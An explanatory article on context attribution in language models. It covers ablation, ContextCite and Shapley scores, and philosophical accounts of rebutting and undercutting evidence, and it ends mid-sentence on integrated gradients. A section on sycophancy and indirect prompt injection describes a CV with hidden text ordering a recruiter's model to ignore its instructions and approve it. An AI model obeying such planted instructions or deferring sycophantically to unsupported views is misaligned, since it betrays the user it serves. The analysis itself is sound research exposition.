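# Telling supporting from undermining context in how language models use evidence

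## What it means for a model to use a piece of context

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large amount of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model can answer many questions from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its numerical parameters. Developers increasingly give it other material to work from too, such as pages from a search engine, the output of a database or calculator, and instructions from the company that runs the service. The context is all the input the model has when it answers, including this material and the user's messages.

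Context attribution methods score each part of the context for its influence on a chosen piece of the model's answer. Readers usually want to know whether the model used a passage as a reason, disputed it or ignored it, which is hard to infer from a score.

### One stream of text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes the conversion. The software starts with a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's directives, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's own turns. It joins them into one sequence and, for most models, inserts special tokens to mark who is speaking. These markers can differ even between chat models built on the same base model. For many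 models, the software also adds a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

Tool results enter the context the same way. A model cannot run a search or look up the weather itself, so it writes a request, and the surrounding application carries it out and appends the result to the chat history, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains. The model then continues from the longer sequence. Retrieved passages usually go in as text too, often numbered so that the model can cite them.

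A model learns in training to treat text differently depending on the markers that precede it, and only this learned behavior keeps the roles apart. *LLMON* (2026), which proposes a new markup language for models, notes that nothing in the design of the networks underlying current models enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only ever a "next token". So a user's opinion, a sentence from a medical journal and an order hidden in a web page all reach the answer through the same channel. This is a security weakness, but it makes measurement easier because one technique works on all three.

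### From next tokens to a whole answer

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. If $R$ is an answer made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, $Q$ is the question and $C$ is the rest of the context, then

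$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Products of this kind shrink quickly. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer with a probability of only about 0.005. Researchers therefore mostly use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The fifty-token answer has a log-probability of 50 × (−0.105), or about −5.3. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean a more likely answer.

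A second scale is the log-odds, or logit. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model must reply "yes" or "no", and with no passages it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. One passage raises this to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.99.

| Context | Probability of "yes" | Odds | Log-probability | Log-odds |
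|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | −0.69 | 0 |
| One passage | 0.90 | 9 to 1 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| Two passages | 0.99 | 99 to 1 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, the two passages contributed about equally (2.2 and 2.4), since one multiplied the odds by nine and the other by eleven. On the log-probability scale, the passage that came first contributed almost six times as much (0.59 against 0.10). *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out context attribution as a problem, fits its scores to log-odds because log-odds can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Neither scale is the correct one, but a score means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses. The choice matters most for short verdicts, because the two scales nearly coincide for a long answer with a tiny probability. For such an answer, both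 scales also oddly count every paraphrase of it as part of "everything else".

### Taking a passage away

The basic experiment is ablation, which measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes when part of the context is removed. The experimenter deletes a passage or replaces it with a placeholder, then runs the model on the edited context and checks how probable the same answer, word for word, is now. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the passage's effect is 2.2 in log-odds. If the answer becomes more likely without the passage, the effect is negative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) counts tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect the output. ContextCite estimates the effects of many passages together from random ablations. The attribution target, meaning the piece of output whose probability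 is measured, can be the whole answer or part of it, such as one sentence or a final verdict.

Another way to run the experiment is to have the model answer several times without the passage and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses four new answers per passage. New answers show the change a user would have seen, and rewording doesn't affect the result as long as the conclusion is the same. Using a fixed answer lets the experimenter detect much smaller shifts, including ones too small to change what the model writes.

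### Causing a statement and supporting it

People who ask where an answer came from can mean two different things, and for years separate groups of researchers used the word "attribution" for each. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls them corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement. The test compares the statement with a source, and it can be strict (the source contains the exact words) or looser (the source is a paraphrase, or the statement follows from it). Because the test uses only these two texts, the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had written it.

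Contributive attribution means finding the sources that caused a model to produce a statement, whether or not they support it. Worledge and colleagues first defined it for training data, comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they extend it to context, where the comparison is with what the model would have produced had the source been missing from the context. They also distinguish a change in probability from a change in meaning. In their example, a model asked for the moon's diameter answers "3,475 kilometers". A source contributed to the meaning if the answer without it would be "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer would be "3,475,000 meters". In the second case, the source may still have changed the probability of the original wording considerably.

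The two kinds of attribution give different results when a model misreads its context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this case to explain why they study causes. Suppose a trial report states that 40 of 400 patients left the study early, and a model writes "40 patients died". A search for support finds nothing, since no passage in the context states or implies any deaths. Without the sentence about the patients who left, the model would be very unlikely to write that number, so ablation identifies that sentence, which an editor needs to correct the error.

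A document can also support an answer that the model didn't get from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have learned the answer in training and attached the citation afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) note that a correct and relevant passage of software documentation can have an attribution score near zero because the model had already learned its content.

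Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small open model answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words of a sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still in the context. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. The experiment shows only that citations can follow surface wording, and the model may well have used the Ledger article the first time. But if copying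 four words into another passage can change a citation, that citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

### Three questions about one passage

Corroboration and contribution don't capture every way a model can use a piece of context. Suppose a user asks whether a food supplement prevents migraines, and the context includes the manufacturer's web page, which claims that it does. One model answers "no" without mentioning the page, while another answers "no" and adds that the page cites no trials. Both models would have been about as likely to answer "no" without the page.

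- **What does the passage say about the claim?** The page gives a reason, if a weak one, to believe that the supplement works. This is a matter of reading, and the answer is the same for both models. (Passages can also count against a claim, or against the evidence for it.)
- **How did the passage change the output?** For the verdict, hardly at all in either case. The sentence about missing trials is another matter: without the page, the second model would almost certainly not have written it.
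- **How did the model treat the passage?** The first apparently ignored it and the second argued against it. A third model might have relied on it and answered "yes".

None of the answers can substitute for another. A fourth model might treat the sales talk as such a strong reason for distrust that the page makes "no" *more* likely, even though the passage supports the claim. The wording of a model's answer is also not enough to establish how the model treated a passage, because a model can rely on a passage without mentioning it.

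The removal test of Zhou and colleagues is a sensible measure of effect, but it groups together different ways a model can treat context. Each piece of information in their study points to a particular answer. The piece counts as influential if the model gives that answer when the piece is present and at most once in four fresh attempts without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gives a different answer when the piece is present, or if it gives the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts without it. The non-influential category therefore includes suggestions that the model ignored, suggestions that prompted a correction, and suggestions that merely reinforced the answer it would have given anyway. The test suits the study's purpose, which is to tell users whether an answer is the model's own or borrowed, but it does not distinguish rebutting a suggestion from ignoring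 it.

An obvious shortcut is to ask the model what it used. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming the information it depended on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 percent, but also did so in 65 percent of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. With training, four small open models learned to judge their own dependence with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. However, their training labels came from the removal test, so if a model had considered a suggestion and rejected it, the correct report was "none".

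### Sycophancy and indirect prompt injection

Sycophancy is one of two failures that make the model's treatment of a passage a practical concern. It means giving a user's stated view more weight than the evidence for it warrants. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes genuine agreement and notes that a shift in response to new evidence may be appropriate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) adds that the standard is the support available when the model answers, whether or not the view turns out to be true. A model that adopts a user's unsupported guess only because the user stated it has given the guess too much weight, even if it happens to be right.

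If an auditor removes the user's remark and the answer changes, the remark had an effect. The remark may have contained a good argument, a fact the model lacked, or only an opinion. To decide whether the change was sycophantic, the auditor has to know whether the model relied on the evidence in the remark or merely on the fact that the user holds the view.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in outside content, such as a web page or a tool result, and the model may obey it against the user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) introduced the attack and showed that it worked on Bing's chat assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as an instruction gaining influence over a system although its source has no legitimate authority to direct that system. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells the recruiter's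 model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview.

Suppose one recruiting assistant approves that CV, and another tells the recruiter that the file contains hidden instructions and scores the applicant on merit. Deleting the hidden text would change both outputs a great deal, so an attribution method that explains the whole output would flag the text in both cases, even though only the first assistant obeyed it. Using the approval as the attribution target would distinguish these two assistants. It would not distinguish the assistant that reported the hidden text from one that missed it and scored the CV as usual, which an auditor would also want to do.

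## Supporting, rebutting and undercutting reasons

Philosophers were studying how one piece of evidence bears on another long before anyone built a language model. Much of the vocabulary comes from John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona who also wrote OSCAR, a program that draws conclusions from evidence and withdraws them when it learns more. An invented example helps to explain the terms. A user asks whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and the context may contain any of four passages:

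- **Passage A** reports a trial in which blood pressure fell in the patients who took the drug and not in the others.
- **Passage B** reports a second trial, just as careful, that points the other way.
- **Passage C** is a notice that the instruments in A's trial were faulty.
- **Passage D** is a history of the company that makes the drug.

A supports the claim that the drug works, and D has no bearing on it. B and C both make it unwise to accept the claim based on A, but only B gives a reason to think the drug doesn't work. C gives no such reason because faulty instruments are no more likely if the drug is useless than if it works.

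### Two ways to defeat a reason

A's trial is a reason to believe that the drug works, but it doesn't prove it, since the result could be a fluke. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, calls this kind of reason prima facie. It creates a presumption in favor of its conclusion, and further information can remove that presumption. A conclusive reason, by contrast, logically entails its conclusion.

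In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock illustrates the difference with swans. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, has a reason to believe that all swans are white. Discovering a black swan in Australia forces that person to give up the conclusion but none of the earlier observations, because those swans were still white. In a deductive argument, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise.

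A defeater is information that removes the force of a prima facie reason, and Pollock recognizes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If the conclusion is that all swans are white, the black swan is a rebutting defeater. So is the word of an ornithologist, Herbert, that not all swans are white, even though Herbert could be mistaken. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between a reason and its conclusion. Suppose Simon, who is very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. It no longer makes sense to rely on Herbert's word, but Simon has given no reason to think that Herbert is wrong about swans, since incompetent people are sometimes right by accident.

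Pollock used another example for years. An object looks red, which gives an observer a reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it and that such lights can make things look red when they aren't. The object's appearance is no longer a reason to believe that it is red, but the observer has no evidence that it is some other color, because red things also look red under red light. C undercuts A in the same way.

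Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defines two ways to defeat a prima facie reason $P$ for $Q$. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny $Q$. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think $P$ might be true even if $Q$ were false, which Pollock writes as $P \otimes Q$, or "P does not guarantee Q". In passage A, C is an undercutting defeater because it is a reason to think the trial could have recorded a fall even if the drug did nothing.

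Pollock holds that rebutting and undercutting are the only kinds of defeat. Several researchers had proposed a third, in which an argument that uses more information defeats one that uses less, but Pollock treats the convincing cases as undercutting. Suppose most patients in A's trial responded to the drug, and a doctor concludes that the next patient will respond. The doctor then learns that this patient has kidney disease, and that people with kidney disease respond at a different rate. This undercuts the inference from the general rate, but it doesn't suggest that the drug will fail, since the rate for kidney patients could be higher.

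### Premises, inferences and conclusions

The idea that a conclusion stands unless something defeats it came into philosophy from law, where H. L. A. Hart introduced the term "defeasible" in 1948. Stephen Toulmin built on Hart's work in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, stressed the difference between warrants and rebuttals. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, summarize his scheme, in which an argument has a claim, data that support it, and a warrant that backs it. In A's case, the data are the lower readings, and the warrant is something like "a careful trial with working instruments shows what a drug does". A rebuttal refutes the claim directly.

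Fox and colleagues add a second way to defeat an argument, which they call discounting, where the attack is on the data or the warrant. They describe it as very similar to Pollock's undercutting, but it covers two kinds of attack. A correction stating that A's figures were a misprint takes away the data, while C leaves the figures as they are and takes away the reason to trust them. Researchers in structured argumentation, the branch of artificial intelligence that models the parts of arguments, usually separate these two kinds and so have three targets of attack.

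| Target of the attack | Example against A | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A correction: the trial recorded no fall | Undermining |
| Inference | C: the instruments were faulty | Undercutting |
| Conclusion | B: another trial points the other way | Rebutting |

Papers use these terms differently. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* (Schweimeier and Schroeder, 2003) uses "undercut" for an attack on a premise, in particular on an assumption made for lack of evidence to the contrary. In its example, a school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming. A driver who can't see the track might assume there is no train, and evidence of a train would then undercut the argument for crossing.

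The line between premise and inference also depends on how much of an argument someone writes down. If the argument for the drug starts only from the recorded readings, C attacks the step from the readings to the drug's effect, but if it also lists "the instruments worked" as a premise, C attacks that premise. Pollock points out that people often leave such background premises out: they give Herbert's word as their reason and don't add that ornithologists are reliable about birds. Web pages and tool results seldom set out their arguments in full either. It is therefore more practical to call a passage in a model's context undercutting if it gives a reason to stop treating other evidence as support for a claim, without saying that the claim is false. On that definition, both C and the correction are undercutting. "Undermining context" can then cover both rebutting and undercutting passages,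 although formal argumentation keeps "undermining" for attacks on a premise.

### When something defeats the defeater

Suppose the context also contains passage E, a letter from the instrument maker showing that the faulty batch went to a different hospital. E defeats C, so A supports the claim again. This is called reinstatement, and it also happens in the swan example, where Simon's warning about Herbert restores the original argument that all swans are white. Whether E helps the claim depends on what else is in the context, because E contains no information about blood pressure and would have been as irrelevant as D if nobody had questioned the instruments.

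Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes a problem of this kind that the OSCAR program solves. An object named Fred looks red to an observer. The observer then learns from Merrill that the observer is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. Fred's new appearance is a reason to think Fred has changed color. The glasses undercut that reason, so OSCAR returns to the conclusion that Fred is red.

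In cases like these, an argument stands if nothing attacks it or if every argument that attacks it has fallen, and it falls if a standing argument attacks it. The reasoner starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then evaluates the arguments they attack, and so on. The reasoner can't start with A or B, because each attacks the other, so the rule doesn't decide between them. Pollock says the reasoner should believe neither, as one would if two equally reliable friends disagreed about whether it was raining.

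The 1994 paper distinguishes two kinds of defeat. Two arguments that block each other are provisionally defeated, so neither conclusion is acceptable, but each argument can still block others. An argument that loses to an unopposed attacker is defeated outright and has no further effect. A doesn't justify the claim that the drug works when combined with either B or C. However, A still prevents the opposite conclusion from being accepted when combined with B, whereas it has no effect when combined with C.

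Phan Minh Dung's 1995 model of argumentation reduces all this to a graph in which points represent arguments and arrows represent attacks. An argument is acceptable if arguments the reasoner has already accepted attack all its attackers. With A, B and C in the graph, a cautious reasoner accepts C because nothing attacks it, and then accepts B because C attacks A, B's only attacker. Adding E, which attacks C, leaves A and B deadlocked again, so the reasoner accepts only E.

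Dung's model has no arrow for support. It doesn't strictly need one, because each point is a whole argument, with its premises and conclusion already joined. But when a model answers from retrieved documents, the points are separate passages. If nothing attacks A or D, both stand, and the arrows don't show that only A is relevant to the drug. Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, notes that many later models added support to Dung's framework and kept Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting. Some versions also put numerical weights on both relations.

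### The same passages as probabilities

Probability theory describes the example in degrees. Let $H$ be the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure. The likelihood ratio of A compares how probable A's report is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

$$\mathrm{LR}_A = \frac{p(A \mid H)}{p(A \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the odds an ideal reader would assign it after reading A. These odds are separate from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, and experiments are needed to test whether a model's "yes" and "no" follow them.

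Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1, A's ratio is 9 and B's is 1/9. A alone then gives a probability of 0.9, and B alone gives 0.1. If A and B are conditionally independent, the ratios simply multiply. Conditional independence means that, for someone who already knew whether the drug works, the result of one trial would be no help in predicting the other. On the log-odds scale the contributions add up, with $O$ for odds:

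$$\log O(H \mid A, B) = \log O(H) + \log \mathrm{LR}_A + \log \mathrm{LR}_B = 0 + 2.2 - 2.2 = 0.$$

So a rebutting passage adds a negative number of its own. C has nothing of its own to add. The instruments are as likely to be faulty with a good drug as with a useless one, so C's ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If C were conditionally independent of A, adding it would leave the total at 2.2 and the probability at 0.9, as though the notice didn't matter. Undercutting therefore requires the two passages to depend on each other, and the calculation needs A's ratio as it stands once C is known:

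$$\log O(H \mid A, C) = \log O(H) + \log \mathrm{LR}_C + \log \frac{p(A \mid H, C)}{p(A \mid \text{not } H, C)}.$$

To see why the last term vanishes, suppose that a trial with working instruments shows a fall with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Faulty instruments show a fall half the time whether or not the drug works. Given C, the ratio is then 0.5/0.5, or 1, and its logarithm is 0. The ratio would also be 1 if the faulty instruments always showed a fall. Undercutting can also be partial. A milder notice, which left an even chance that the instruments had worked, would give a ratio of 0.7/0.3 and a probability of 0.7 that the drug works.

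| Passages | Odds | Log-odds | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or C alone, or D alone | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 0.1 |

A reader with A and B ends up at 0.5, and so does a reader with A and C or with nothing but the company history. The first has two good trials that disagree, the second has one worthless trial, and the third has no evidence at all. The number doesn't show which is which, but new information can. Passage E, which clears the instruments, raises the second reader to 0.9 and leaves the first at 0.5. The notice about faulty instruments lowers the first reader to 0.1 and does nothing to the second, who has already seen it. Sensible next steps differ too. The first reader should find out why the trials disagree,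 and the second should look for a trial with instruments that work. (A third, independent trial like A would take all of them to 0.9, so it wouldn't reveal the difference.)

Some passages don't fit either category well. Suppose C instead reported that the researchers had swapped the labels of the two patient groups. This notice also has no bearing on the drug by itself. Combined with A, though, it reverses the result, so A's ratio becomes 1/9 and the probability falls to 0.1. The notice undercuts A's argument for the claim and, together with A, gives an argument against it.

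A ratio that moves toward 1 is also not enough to identify an undercutting passage. A press release about A's trial gives 0.9 alone, as A does, but its ratio given A is 1, so a reader who has already seen A learns nothing from it. A has moved the press release's ratio to 1, just as C did to A's, but A gives no reason to distrust the press release. In this example, C differs from A because it has no effect alone, and a reader can confirm from the text that C casts doubt on A.

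### Objections to the probabilistic reading

Pollock would not have accepted this account, because he argued for decades that degrees of justification don't behave like probabilities. His 2001 paper gives the example of an engineer who calculates the size of a bridge girder from 100 independent measurements, each with a 0.99 probability of being right. The probability that all of them are right is 0.37, so on a probabilistic view the engineer could never rely on the result, yet engineers rely on such calculations all the time. Pollock concludes that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, however many premises it has.

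Verheij, who defends the probabilistic approach, replies that conclusions that are only presumptively justified don't always combine. If one witness implicates one suspect and a second witness implicates another, there is some support for each accusation but none for both together. The reply also seems right about the girder. The 100 measurements probably do contain an error, and an engineer who allows a safety margin can accept that.

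Pollock also doubted that two reasons for the same belief make it stronger. Suppose Brown and Smith both report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. In a community where people back up each other's statements only when they are lying, the second report would make the story less credible. Pollock's solution is to reason from the probability that a statement is true when two different people assert it. Otherwise, he holds, two arguments justify a conclusion only as well as the stronger one does. The probabilistic reading also requires information about how the sources are related. Assuming conditional independence, two trials like A give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99.

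The two approaches treat rebuttal more similarly than Pollock's criticism suggests. In Pollock's 2001 theory, a weaker opposing argument of strength $y$ reduces the justification provided by an argument of strength $x$ to $x - y$, much as a rebutting passage subtracts from the log-odds. An opposing argument that is at least as strong reduces the justification to zero.

Undercutting is harder to express in probabilities, and the result depends heavily on the definitions. Verheij counts something as a prima facie reason if it gives its conclusion any probability above zero. New circumstances defeat the reason only if they make the conclusion impossible or contradict the reason's premises. A defeater that makes the conclusion impossible is also a conclusive reason for the opposite, so Verheij finds that it both undercuts and rebuts. Under these definitions, C wouldn't count as a defeater, since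 it leaves the claim at 0.5. To keep Pollock's distinction, a probabilistic account has to track how one passage changes the effect of another, as the calculation with A and C did.

Beliefs that come directly from experience raise another difficulty. The usual rule for learning from evidence, conditionalization, sets the new probability of a claim to its old probability given the evidence. According to Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that neither this rule nor a well-known generalization of it allows anything to undercut such beliefs. The philosopher Brian Miller gives the example of a person looking at a bicycle. If the person's beliefs about its color start out independent of their beliefs about whether their color vision is working, the two stay independent after the person looks and updates. Later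 doubts about their color vision would then not affect their belief about the bicycle's color. Gallow proposes a new updating rule, while Miller argues that conditionalization is only one part of a probabilistic theory of perception and that the other part can create the missing dependence. The drug example avoids the problem because the reader learns that A *reports* a fall, and the reliability of the instruments affects how strongly that report supports the claim that the drug works. If the reader kept only the conclusion that the drug works, with no record of why, C could not undercut the support for it.

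Philosophers also disagree about what undercutting is. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, considers a pollster who finds that 87 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen Texans say they will vote Republican, then learns that they chose their answers by flipping a coin. On a simple version of the standard view, the coin flips undercut the poll because they are a reason to deny that its result is due to how Texans will vote. Sturgeon asks why denying this should stop the poll from supporting its conclusion. With rebuttal the answer is easy, since nobody can rationally believe both a claim and its denial. But a person can rationally believe both that about 87 percent of Texans will vote Republican and that the poll's result has some other cause. Demircioglu goes further in *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat*, which examines several attempts to define the notion, finds them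 all defective, and concludes that no adequate one exists.

The red light and the faulty instruments are still clear cases, so the lack of an agreed definition mostly affects borderline cases. Another of Sturgeon's objections matters more in practice. As *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) summarizes it, an undercutting defeater works only together with a belief about what the original belief is based on. C would then give a reason for doubt only to readers who think their confidence in the drug rests on A. A language model may have learned about the drug from many other trials during training. If so, it could understand C and still have good reason to leave its answer unchanged.

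## How attribution scores are computed and what their sign means

Suppose a model reads passage A, the trial in which blood pressure fell, and passage B, the trial that points the other way. It answers that the drug works. A supports this answer and B undermines it, but whether B's attribution score is negative depends partly on the method, since some methods can't produce negative scores. It also depends on which part of the answer the method explains.

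### ContextCite step by step

Several later methods build on ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) or use it for comparison. ContextCite uses random ablations to estimate the effects of many passages together, in five steps.

1. Split the context into $d$ sources. These are usually sentences, but they can also be words, paragraphs or whole documents.
2. Toss a fair coin for each source to decide whether it stays. A list $v$ of ones and zeros records the result, with a 1 for each source that stays.
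3. Delete the other sources, run the model on what is left, and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$.
5. After 32 or more such runs, fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the list:

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. It estimates how much including the source raises or lowers the log-odds of the answer.

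The fitting procedure, LASSO, chooses the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j)-\hat{g}(v_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which sets the weakest ones to exactly zero. (Cohen-Wang and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.01$.) The penalty treats positive and negative weights alike, so it doesn't favor either sign.

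Passages A, B and D have eight possible subsets. Suppose the model's log-odds for the verdict "the drug works" match those of an ideal reader. In every subset, A adds 2.2 to the log-odds, B subtracts 2.2, and D, the company history, changes nothing. A linear model fits these log-odds perfectly, so the scores are 2.2, −2.2 and 0, apart from a little shrinkage due to the penalty.

Real contexts are much longer. In the datasets Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the average length ranged from 32 sentences for news articles to 166 for Wikipedia articles. Fitting 166 weights would normally take at least 166 runs, but ContextCite needs fewer because most sentences don't affect a given statement. If only $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of runs grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two of them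 accounted for most of the answer, and 32 runs were enough to find them. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula described the model well.

ContextCite can reuse the same 32 runs for every sentence of an answer. To explain one sentence, it uses the probability of that sentence given the context, the question and the part of the answer before it.

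Scores are hard to compare across answers. In one of the paper's examples, the top source for a sentence in a news summary has a score of 34.3, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 800 trillion. In another, the top source for a short answer about a musician scores 1.82. The news sentence is full of names and figures that the model would almost never produce without the article, so its higher score doesn't show that the model treated its source as more reliable.

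Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Testing whether the scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attribution scores by whether they predict what happens when sources disappear. They use two metrics. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ sources with the highest scores:

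$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q).$$

A larger drop means that the method found sources the answer depended on more.

The other metric, the linear datamodeling score, evaluates the whole list of scores. The experimenter draws random subsets of the sources, adds up the scores in each, and uses each total as a prediction. The metric is the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the answer. If A scores 2.2 and B scores −2.2, the totals are 2.2 for A alone, 0 for both and −2.2 for B alone. If the actual probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they are in the same order as the totals, so the metric is 1, its highest value. It would still be 1 if every score were ten times too large, because only the order matters.

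The main evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a single Wikipedia article, questions that require facts from several documents, and news articles to summarize. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the answers, and each sentence of an answer was a separate attribution target. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the simpler methods in the comparison. It did less well on the linear datamodeling score when the sources were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. A user can check a particular case by holding out a few runs and testing whether the fitted formula predicts them.

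### Other methods, with and without a sign

The simplest alternative, **leave-one-out**, removes one passage at a time and scores it by how much the answer's log-probability falls. The score is negative if removing the passage makes the answer more likely. This takes one run per passage, which is slow for long contexts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores, assuming that the model's behavior is reasonably stable.

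**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To calculate one, add the passages to an empty context in some order and note how much the log-odds change when passage $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $d!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[g(\text{earlier passages and } i) - g(\text{earlier passages})\big].$$

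The sign means the same as before. Nobody can run every order for a long context, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a regression much like ContextCite's, but gives some runs more weight than others. With ten passages, a run that keeps only one counts 70 times as much as a run that keeps five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this weighting and found that treating all runs equally identified more influential sources, especially with few runs.

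For A, B and D, leave-one-out and Shapley values give the same scores as ContextCite, as long as leave-one-out also uses log-odds. The methods can give different scores when one passage changes another's effect, as C (the notice about faulty instruments) changes the effect of A.

**Attention.** Transformers, the usual design for language models, have many components called attention heads. At each step, each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. A formula called softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to one. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes an experimental design that instead subtracts some weights from others, so that 45 percent of the total is negative. With softmax alone, average attention measures only magnitude, and not very dependably. In the ContextCite evaluation, it came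 close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

AT2, a later method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns one coefficient for each attention head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effects of deletions. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each takes about 64,000 model runs. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those of a method that makes many deletions for each answer. The scores have no fixed unit because training rewards correlation with the effects of deletions, not matching their size.

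AT2's scores can be negative because the coefficients can be, but the sign is hard to interpret. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention contributes to the model's whole range of predictions, not just the token it outputs. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to words relevant to both. If a verdict is a single token, the model computes its attention before the software picks "yes" or "no", so AT2 would give B the same score for either verdict.

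**Gradients.** A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a gradient measures how much the answer's log-probability would change if one of those numbers changed very slightly. Adding up the absolute values of the gradients for a passage gives the gradient norm, which has no sign. Multiplying each gradient by its number and adding the products keeps the sign, but this score did worse than the norm in the ContextCite evaluation.

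Very small changes are a poor guide to what happens when a whole passage disappears. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input $x'$, such as a blank, to the real input $x$:

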